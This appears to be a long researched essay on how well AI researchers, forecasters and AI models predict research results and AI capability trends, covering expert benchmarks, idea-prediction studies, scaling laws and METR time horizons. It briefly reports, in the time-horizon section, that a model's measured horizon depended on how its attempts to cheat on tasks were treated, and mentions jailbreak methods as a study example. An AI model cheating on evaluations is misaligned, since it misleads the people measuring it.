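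The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and multipliers often differ widely between them. Two other leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, which is the score for matching the experts. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

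Opus 5.5's lead in the quality of the final result was much smaller. Measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, it got 14% further than the best experts (interval 1% to 31%). A small lead in score can save many hours because progress slows during an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few percent, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same point in half the time.

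The experts would have won this contest a year earlier. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a multiplier of 0.28, meaning the expert baseline needed only about 28% as much chip time as the model. Until then, the multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The quality of final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break, so the recent acceleration is in how efficiently models use experiments rather than in how good their final results are.

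The expert baseline in TasteVal is hard to beat because it uses the best attempt at each task, chosen after the scores were known. With 24 experts and eight tasks, that is the best of three attempts on average, whereas each model's result is an average over six runs per task. A typical expert did worse than the baseline, and Jaffe and Sherburn report large differences among the experts. They recruited no beginners, so TasteVal can't show how much of the experts' performance came from experience.

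### What the strongest experts did

The transcripts show that the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between runs of the same setup. Later they discarded any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. People also typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

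Measuring the noise first helps researchers avoid mistaking chance differences between seeds for real improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn observed this habit in successful attempts but did not test whether it caused the success. Fable 5.1 mostly didn't measure the noise and still performed about as well as the experts or better, perhaps because the benchmark's scores contain little noise.

The experts also learned during the task. An automated monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or broke other rules, and gave the reason. The share of proposals it rejected was 69% lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt. After rejections and cancellations, they got at most 38 results in 40 hours of chip time, or about one an hour, which is steadier feedback than most research projects offer.

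Jaffe and Sherburn designed tasks that usually take less than ten minutes to score, and they only accepted those on which an expert could make large gains within 40 hours. The experts mostly succeeded by combining known techniques. An AI model classified 72% of their final submissions this way, 20% as tuning an existing recipe, 8% as substantially changing a component, and none as introducing a new one. The benchmark doesn't test how well people choose which problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments but report no such predictions from the experts, so the benchmark doesn't measure people's calibration either.

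Researchers often have to work without a ready-made score, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring function and the validation data. Two models had to devise their own ways of measuring progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Opus 4.5 mostly tested its solutions on data held out from its training set, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the share of the multiplier Opus 5.0 kept is 19% to 104%, which includes no loss.

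No expert attempted these versions. Experts might lose less than the models did, since building a good measure of progress is part of their job, or they might lose just as much. Anand's participants also saw a validation score after every run, so human skill showed up in both experiments only where people got a clear score quickly.

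## Whether researchers can predict which idea will work

Someone choosing a research idea may wait months for a result, unlike the experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited, so even a modest ability to predict which ideas will work would save a lot of effort.

### Twenty-five researchers and 45 pairs of ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of this ability from conference papers. A typical AI paper compares a new method with several older ones on a set of benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out pairs of methods compared in the same paper and describe each without its results. The winner was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. One pair, for example, consists of two ways to jailbreak a language model (get round its safety training), and the task is to predict which succeeds more often. The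 researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Students then checked the rest against the original papers, which left 1,585 test pairs.

The human comparison used 45 of these pairs, all from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They covered five topics, including reasoning and AI agents. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five per topic. The researchers had written an average of 18.6 papers, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. Each researcher spent about nine minutes per pair picking a winner and giving a reason.

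The majority vote of the five researchers was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as random guessing. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. This system was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the full test set, which also includes fields such as computer vision and robotics.

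Forty-five pairs are too few to estimate the researchers' accuracy precisely. Their score of 48.9% has a standard error of √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45) ≈ 0.075, so a rough 95% interval runs from 34% to 64%. That rules out a panel that is right 75% of the time, but not one that is right 60% of the time. Individual researchers might also be slightly better than chance. If each were right 55% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right 59% of the time, well within the interval.

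The system's interval on these pairs is about 50% to 78%, which overlaps with the researchers'. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, a gap of seven pairs or more would arise by chance about 13% of the time. So the results on the 45 pairs are evidence, but not proof, that the system is better than the experts. The much larger test set gives far stronger evidence that the system has some skill.

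Wen and colleagues also calculated that using only the best researcher on each topic would give a score of 60.0%. They call this a ceiling for human performance, but they identified the best researchers by their scores on the same test. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average 69%. That figure would be lower for researchers who tend to give the same answers, but 60% is still not evidence that each group contained one person with real skill.

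### Agreement without accuracy

Researchers' answers matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. This figure overstates how much they agreed, because each researcher's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time. The 75.1% figure implies that any two researchers in a group picked the same idea on roughly 55% to 63% of pairs of ideas, which is only a little more than chance. The beliefs they shared did not help them identify the winning idea.

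People who run A/B tests agree with one another much more, but seem no better at prediction. In an A/B test, a company shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page at random and counts which leads to more purchases or sign-ups. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports on 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience who tried to pick the winners of 50 past tests from screenshots. They were right 48.5% of the time overall and 49.3% of the time on their high-confidence answers. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

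Any two practitioners gave the same answer on about three-quarters of the tests, a kappa of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dooskin estimates that the 15 practitioners provided about as much independent information as 1.8 people would, because they mostly repeated one another's beliefs about what makes a page work. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, is developing an AI product that predicts the results of such tests, so it would benefit from evidence that experts do badly. But the paper also cites an older survey in which more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 correct answers out of 8, again about chance.

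A/B tests depend on how visitors behave, so they provide little direct evidence about machine learning. But they do show that a second expert can be a weak check on the first, because two experts who learned the same folk wisdom will agree whether or not it is true.

### Absent cues and unlearned cues

On Kahneman and Klein's account, experts may score at chance because nothing in the description of an idea predicts whether it will win, or because they have not learned the cues that do. If a model trained on past results beats chance on new cases, such cues exist. They may exist even if the model fails, since another model or more data might find them.

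Screenshots from A/B tests may well lack cues to which version will win. On tests with a statistically significant winner, the agreement between Dooskin's AI judge and the real outcomes had a kappa of only 0.11, with an interval that included zero. The descriptions in Wen and colleagues' test clearly do contain cues, because 77% accuracy on 1,585 pairs is far above chance.

GPT-4.1 learned most of these cues from the 6,000 training pairs. Before fine-tuning, it scored about 52%. When it was fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 48%, probably because the reasoning it learned from was often unsound.

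The models were scored more strictly than the researchers. They saw each pair twice, in both orders, and got credit only if they picked the winner both times, while the researchers answered each pair only once. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A model that guessed at random the first time and then picked the same idea again would score 50%. So GPT-4.1 may have had some skill even before fine-tuning.

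If the cues exist, the researchers failed because they hadn't learned them, and they had little opportunity to do so. A researcher may see the outcome of 20 to 40 of their own ideas in a decade, while the model trained on 6,000 comparisons. Researchers read about many more ideas, but a paper usually presents a method together with its results, so they rarely commit to a prediction before seeing the results.

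Researchers may also have learned the wrong cues. Wen and colleagues found that in pairs where the more mathematically complex idea performed worse, people often chose it anyway. They seem to have judged how sophisticated the idea was instead of how well it would work, an example of attribute substitution.

People may not be able to learn what the model learned. The cues may be so faint that only a system that weighs thousands of cases consistently, like the formulas that beat Meehl's clinicians, can use them. An experiment could test this by giving researchers several hundred pairs, telling them the answer after each one, and measuring whether their accuracy improves on new pairs.

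### Two objections

The inference that researchers failed to learn valid cues depends on published comparisons, and authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones. A model could therefore do well just by recognising which method is new. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On pairs where a given shortcut would not have helped, the system's accuracy averaged 68.5%. Shortcuts may therefore explain part of its success, but probably not most of it.

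Mule and colleagues found clearer signs of such a shortcut in their own data. They paired ideas from leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by benchmark score, and trained a small model that picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. On the easiest pairs, nearly all their trained models tended to pick the newer idea. One model sometimes gave recency as a reason for its choice, although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods do tend to rank higher on leaderboards, but that doesn't help a researcher choose between two untried ideas. The models' accuracy also fell to 49% or lower on leaderboards outside language processing. Still, one of them scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set without training on it, so the two datasets must share some real cues.

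The best check uses ideas that nobody selected for their results. Wen and colleagues had 33 such cases, each pairing an unpublished idea with an existing method. Their system was right on 21, or 63.6%, with a rough interval of 47% to 80%. That range is consistent with a system that keeps much of its skill on new ideas and with one that does no better than guessing.

The way the pairs were selected may also have made the test unfairly hard for people. Both methods in a pair were good enough for somebody to publish or use as a comparison, while most failures stay unpublished. The test therefore hardly measures the ability to reject hopeless ideas, which is a large part of deciding what to work on. A researcher might be good at that and still be unable to choose between two respectable ideas.

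Another objection is that the task was artificial. The researchers received a flat $50 and read summaries of other people's methods. Someone choosing a real project can think about it for weeks, talk to colleagues and run a small pilot experiment. The test is weak evidence of how well researchers choose projects under those conditions, but it is a reasonable test of intuition, which is supposed to work quickly.

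### Rating ideas before and after someone tries them

Researchers had longer to test each idea in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and came from either human experts or an AI system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already rated them on paper. The study randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper about it. A panel of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had the idea.

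The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column is the correlation, across ideas, between the ratings before and after.

| Rating | Source of ideas | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 19 human | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness | 24 AI | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Excitement | 19 human | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Excitement | 24 AI | 5.7 | 3.9 | −0.32 |
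| Overall | 19 human | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| Overall | 24 AI | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The reviewers' average rating for the effectiveness of human ideas was almost exactly right, but they could not tell which of those ideas would work better. Their average rating for AI ideas was wrong. They rated AI ideas clearly higher than human ideas before anyone had tried them. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower, but with so few projects the difference was not statistically significant.

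The correlations are also uncertain. With 19 ideas, a correlation of 0.02 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.5, so researchers may still have a moderate ability to rank ideas. Noise in the ratings would hide some of that ability. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) analysed expert ratings of 98 ideas from the same research programme by splitting each idea's reviewers into two groups. The groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. Ratings this inconsistent cannot correlate strongly with anything. Noise therefore partly explains the weak correlations, but knowing this does not make the ratings more useful for choosing a project.

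The reviewers' comments suggest why their first ratings were such poor predictions. Before there were results, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but still rated the idea. After the experiments, nearly all reviewers discussed how well the method had performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs they had overlooked before. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which weakened the results. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six and still found that ratings fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ones.

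### Knowing which results are predictable

Experts who usually cannot predict results would still be useful if they knew which results they could predict. Natural scientists seem able to tell. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Experts in the relevant subfields, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, got about 20% right. The AI models tested got between 14% and 26%.

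The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. Since their overall accuracy was only 20%, they can have given the highest rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. The models' own ratings barely predicted whether their answers would be right. But the models did better on questions the experts considered predictable, so the experts' ratings reflected something about the questions and not just the limits of their own knowledge.

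We don't know whether machine learning researchers are also more accurate when they feel confident. Wen and colleagues asked them for a choice and a reason but not a probability, so we can't check this from their results. The natural scientists might have an advantage because many experiments in physics or chemistry follow from established theory, while machine learning has few theories that predict whether a new method will beat an old one. The A/B-testing practitioners, who also have little theory to go on, were no more accurate when they were confident.

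### Newer models, with every idea tested

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether AI models can predict the results of ideas and programs that the teams ran themselves, so the tests aren't limited to ideas that were published. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a report analysing the data and had them choose the better of two solutions to a machine learning problem without running either. The models were right on 61.5% of 18,438 pairs.

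In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict scores rather than just choose between two options. Three AI models proposed changes to working solutions for eight past Kaggle contests, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. One proposal was to train a second model and average its predictions with those of the first. The three AI models then implemented their proposals, and five models predicted the score each change would produce. Of 288 proposals, 269 yielded usable results.

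The best predictor, Opus 5.5, correctly said whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual changes (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues estimate that always running the idea this model ranked highest would yield, on average, √0.49 = 70% of the gain from the best idea. R² varied greatly between tasks, and was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

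The figure of 82% partly reflects how the team collected the ideas. They asked for half of the changes to be meant to improve the score and half to make it worse, so a predictor could often guess the direction from a change's evident purpose. Researchers usually choose among ideas that are all meant to help, which is harder.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes, but Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme. When the true change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. That doesn't show it was too cautious, because a forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions less extreme than the outcomes, as with Julie's grades. A better test is the average actual change for a given predicted change. The line Bansal and colleagues fitted to predicted against actual changes has a slope of 0.61. Dividing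 R² by that slope gives the slope of actual against predicted changes, which is 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8. A predicted gain of one standard deviation therefore went with an actual gain of about 0.8 on average.

These results strengthen the case that valid cues exist, at least for changes to ordinary machine learning programs. They don't show how people compare, because no human experts predicted the same outcomes. Experienced Kaggle contestants might match Opus 5.5 on such tasks, where they get a score soon after each attempt, but they might still do no better than chance on research ideas that take months to test.

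Choosing what to try also takes more than predicting results, since an experiment with an obvious result may not be worth running. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents read recent papers, propose five small follow-up experiments at a time, estimate each one's chance of passing a preset threshold, and rank the five by how worthwhile they were. Other AI models then attempted all 415 experiments and judged their value. The agents' probabilities were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often such experiments succeed. Their top-ranked experiments matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better choices than the experiments the agents had proposed first.

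## How regular the growth of AI capability is

Nobody can learn to forecast AI capabilities years ahead unless they grow in some regular way. Scaling laws are the best evidence that they do. These laws predict a model's loss well, but they are less reliable for predicting what the model can do, which is what most people want to know.

### From compute to loss

A simple scaling law has the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

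In the formula L = E + A·C^(−α), L is the trained model's loss, and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−α), is the reducible error. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, A and α by fitting the formula to completed training runs.

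Suppose α is 0.05. A hundredfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible error by 100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79. Halving the reducible error would take 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

The formula assumes that developers divide compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more detailed law, in which one part of the reducible error shrinks as the model gains parameters and another shrinks as it gets more data. If both exponents are 0.1, ten times the parameters and ten times the data reduce each part to 10^(−0.1) ≈ 79% of its previous size. That takes a hundred times the compute, which matches the example above.

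In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. Few AI forecasts have extrapolated that far and been accurate.

A researcher could nonetheless train many models without noticing such a law. Lourie and colleagues fitted one to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw one that extrapolated poorly, and with 256 they saw one that extrapolated accurately. Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

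Extrapolation is risky even when the law is real, because two formulas can agree on all the data and disagree beyond it. For example, L = 2 + 2·C^(−0.1) and L = 1 + 3·C^(−0.061) differ by less than 0.02 between C = 1 and C = 100. At C = 1,000,000 they differ by about 0.2, and the first eventually levels off at 2 and the second at 1. Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when laws they fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but gave widely varying estimates of E.

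The problem also affected Lourie and colleagues' comparison of two designs, which differ in where the network rescales the numbers passing through it. The formulas predicted that the second design would eventually overtake the first if each had its own E, but that the first would stay ahead if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred the first, partly because it was easier to tune. Experienced judgment may therefore still help researchers decide how far to trust a formula.

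### From loss to abilities

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) contrasts the well-established scaling laws for loss with the much less conclusive research on specific abilities.

Steady improvement on the steps of a task can produce sudden improvement on the whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model was far from being able to do the task.

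Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. The pattern could also depend on details of the test. Three of the ten tasks that two studies had in common followed different trends in each. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better ways of measuring performance might make more tasks predictable.

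More recent work has found a firmer link between loss and ability, but only for models trained on the same data. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues, such models have about the same abilities when they have the same loss. A researcher can therefore choose between two designs by seeing which reaches a given loss with less compute, but the finding doesn't tell them what a model with that loss will be able to do.

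A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that earlier research claimed to predict accuracy from loss only when accuracy was averaged over many carefully selected tasks. Forecasters of AI progress therefore often use broad measures of capability.

### How well broad trends have held

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced one such measure, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in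 two hours. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real jobs are messier.

METR (2026) published revised estimates in January. The last two columns of the table extend each rate into the future.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 640 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 16,000 times |
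| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.5 million times |

The time horizon has clearly grown roughly exponentially. But the choice of starting year changes a five-year forecast by a factor of more than 2,000.

Data from 2026 allow a rough test of the three rates over one year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours. The rates in the table imply that the best model a year later would reach about 19, 37 or 92 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026 and added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models could finish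 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A working week of 40 hours is close to the middle forecast of 37. The test is rough because METR changed the tasks and because the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

The rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any one model. METR estimated the horizon of a model it tested in June 2026 at anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated attempts to cheat. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon were twice too long, the doubling time would stay the same. *WeirdML Time Horizons*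 also found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about five months, on a different benchmark of machine learning tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the record on this index has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026. Extending the line from the 137 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024 gives about 167 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that its score is "just one data point".

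Whether such growth counts as steady depends partly on the units. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. A forecast that a particular score will keep rising can be tested, but the claim that "AI progress is steady" is too vague to test unless the scale is specified.

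### Breaks in the trends

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change in the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, including Epoch's index and METR's time horizon, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

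Even the date of the break is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with growth of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have predicted about 149 for November 2026, which is 25 points below Fable 5.2's actual score. At 8 points a year, closing that gap would have taken another three years.

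The fourth measure, an index built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed reinforcement learning at the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. Jaffe and Sherburn found a break in models' efficiency but none in the quality of their results. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A researcher who extrapolates from coding to all intellectual work could therefore be badly wrong even if the coding trend continues.

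A second break may be under way. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

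In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. If progress instead continues steadily at the new, doubled pace, extrapolating from the same data gives a much later date. One observed speed-up isn't enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating or hold steady at the faster pace.

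### A trend, a formula and an intuition

People who cite these graphs to defend researchers' long-range judgment may be combining three claims: that a trend exists, that a formula can extend it, and that a researcher's intuition has learned it. The first two can be true without the third. Eclipses, for example, are highly regular, and astronomers can calculate their dates centuries ahead, but someone who has watched the sky for decades will usually have no feeling for when the next one is due.

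There is strong evidence that AI capability follows trends, but formulas for predicting it have a more mixed record. The GPT-4 forecast succeeded, while another extrapolation failed within months. It used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the length of the tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. The median forecast was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026. That estimate is uncertain because the model solved nearly all the test tasks, but even its lowest value, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

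None of this tests researchers' intuition, because in each case somebody collected measurements and a computer fitted a curve. A fair test would ask researchers for forecasts before showing them the graph, then compare their accuracy with the curve's. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that scaling laws have shown regularity but say that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. They write this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND that language models largely drafted.

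### When the training method changes

A researcher who entered the field in late 2016 has ten years of experience by late 2026, but about eight of them came before the first reasoning models. During much of that time, researchers could make a good guess at what the next language model could do from how much larger it was and how much more text its developers had used. Once reinforcement learning became important, progress on a task also depended heavily on whether a computer could check success at it. A researcher who still relied on size and data alone would have expected too little progress in mathematics and programming.

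In Hogarth's terms, the setting where the researcher learned no longer matches the one where they have to predict. They may not notice the mismatch in their daily work, because old skills such as finding a bug or recognising a noisy result still work. A newcomer knows less but also has fewer outdated expectations.

A researcher who has worked through several such changes might reply that the changes follow a pattern. METR's longest trend begins with GPT-2 in 2019, which only continued text, and runs through chatbots to reasoning models, yet a single exponential fits the whole period fairly well. Perhaps researchers reliably find a new method as the gains from the old one slow down, and experienced researchers have learned to expect this, while newcomers mistake each slowdown for the end of progress.

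Veterans might also know how a new method typically develops. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the recent fast growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that fiftyfold by shifting half its budget to it. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The post's full title gives the pace at the time as tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal reports the same rate for November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, though the forecast also covers 2027.

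This reply is somewhat persuasive, since Hogarth and colleagues accept that a changing environment can be kind if the pattern of change is visible. But a researcher sees perhaps three or four major changes of method in a career, far too few to learn from practice when they will come or how large they will be. METR's doubling times also shortened over the period, so the pattern was not constant. And anyone with figures for how developers divide their compute could make the argument about budgets.

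## How researchers' forecasts of AI progress have scored

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates to be compared with what happened, but many of the forecasters do not train models. Organisers of tournaments and surveys also count economists, policy staff and people who study AI risks as experts, and they rarely publish separate scores for machine learning researchers.

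### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a top-forty song and winning the World Series of Poker. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to try.

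An analyst scored the median answers in February 2023. The forecasts implied that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be feasible by then, and the analyst judged that 10 were, with a 90% interval from 7 to 15. The researchers got the overall pace about right but were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

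The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But giving every task the same chance, 9/32 = 28%, would have scored 0.22. The analyst's method made the forecasts look cruder than they were, because it rounded most of them down to 10%, 50% or 90%. If we instead draw straight lines between the points the researchers gave, the average forecast was 37% for tasks that happened and 25% for the others. The Brier score is no better, at 0.22, and with only 32 tasks a 12-point gap could easily arise by chance.

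The verdicts on individual tasks are also open to dispute. Readers persuaded the analyst to reverse two, on whether AI had beaten the best StarCraft players and whether it could explain its own play, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The analyst also decided that AI could not yet get high marks for a high school essay. Microsoft's Bing chatbot probably could, but it came out slightly too late to be included, which would have moved the score to 0.24.

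Some forecasts may have missed because labs chose to work on other things, rather than because the task was impossible. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at the video game Angry Birds within six years. That forecast counted as a miss, but apparently no leading lab had seriously tried. Forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. When AI Impacts asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years. When it asked for the chance of this within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

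AI Impacts ran a second survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Cotra and Piper write that the researchers expected AI to need years to write a high school history essay or to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. One critic concluded that the first group had simply been lucky. That may be too harsh, but it is odd that researchers anticipated ChatGPT's abilities about as well from six years away as from six months, when the second group had more information.

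### Learning from a bad first year

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The 60 to 70 participants were forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, and most had no special knowledge of machine learning. The table compares their forecasts for the first year with the results.

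| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Steinhardt's group had created MATH, yet he had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. Their prediction of 52% for 2025 had surprised him, but AI almost reached that level three years early. He suspected that most of his colleagues would have done worse still, but none of them had registered a forecast that could be checked.

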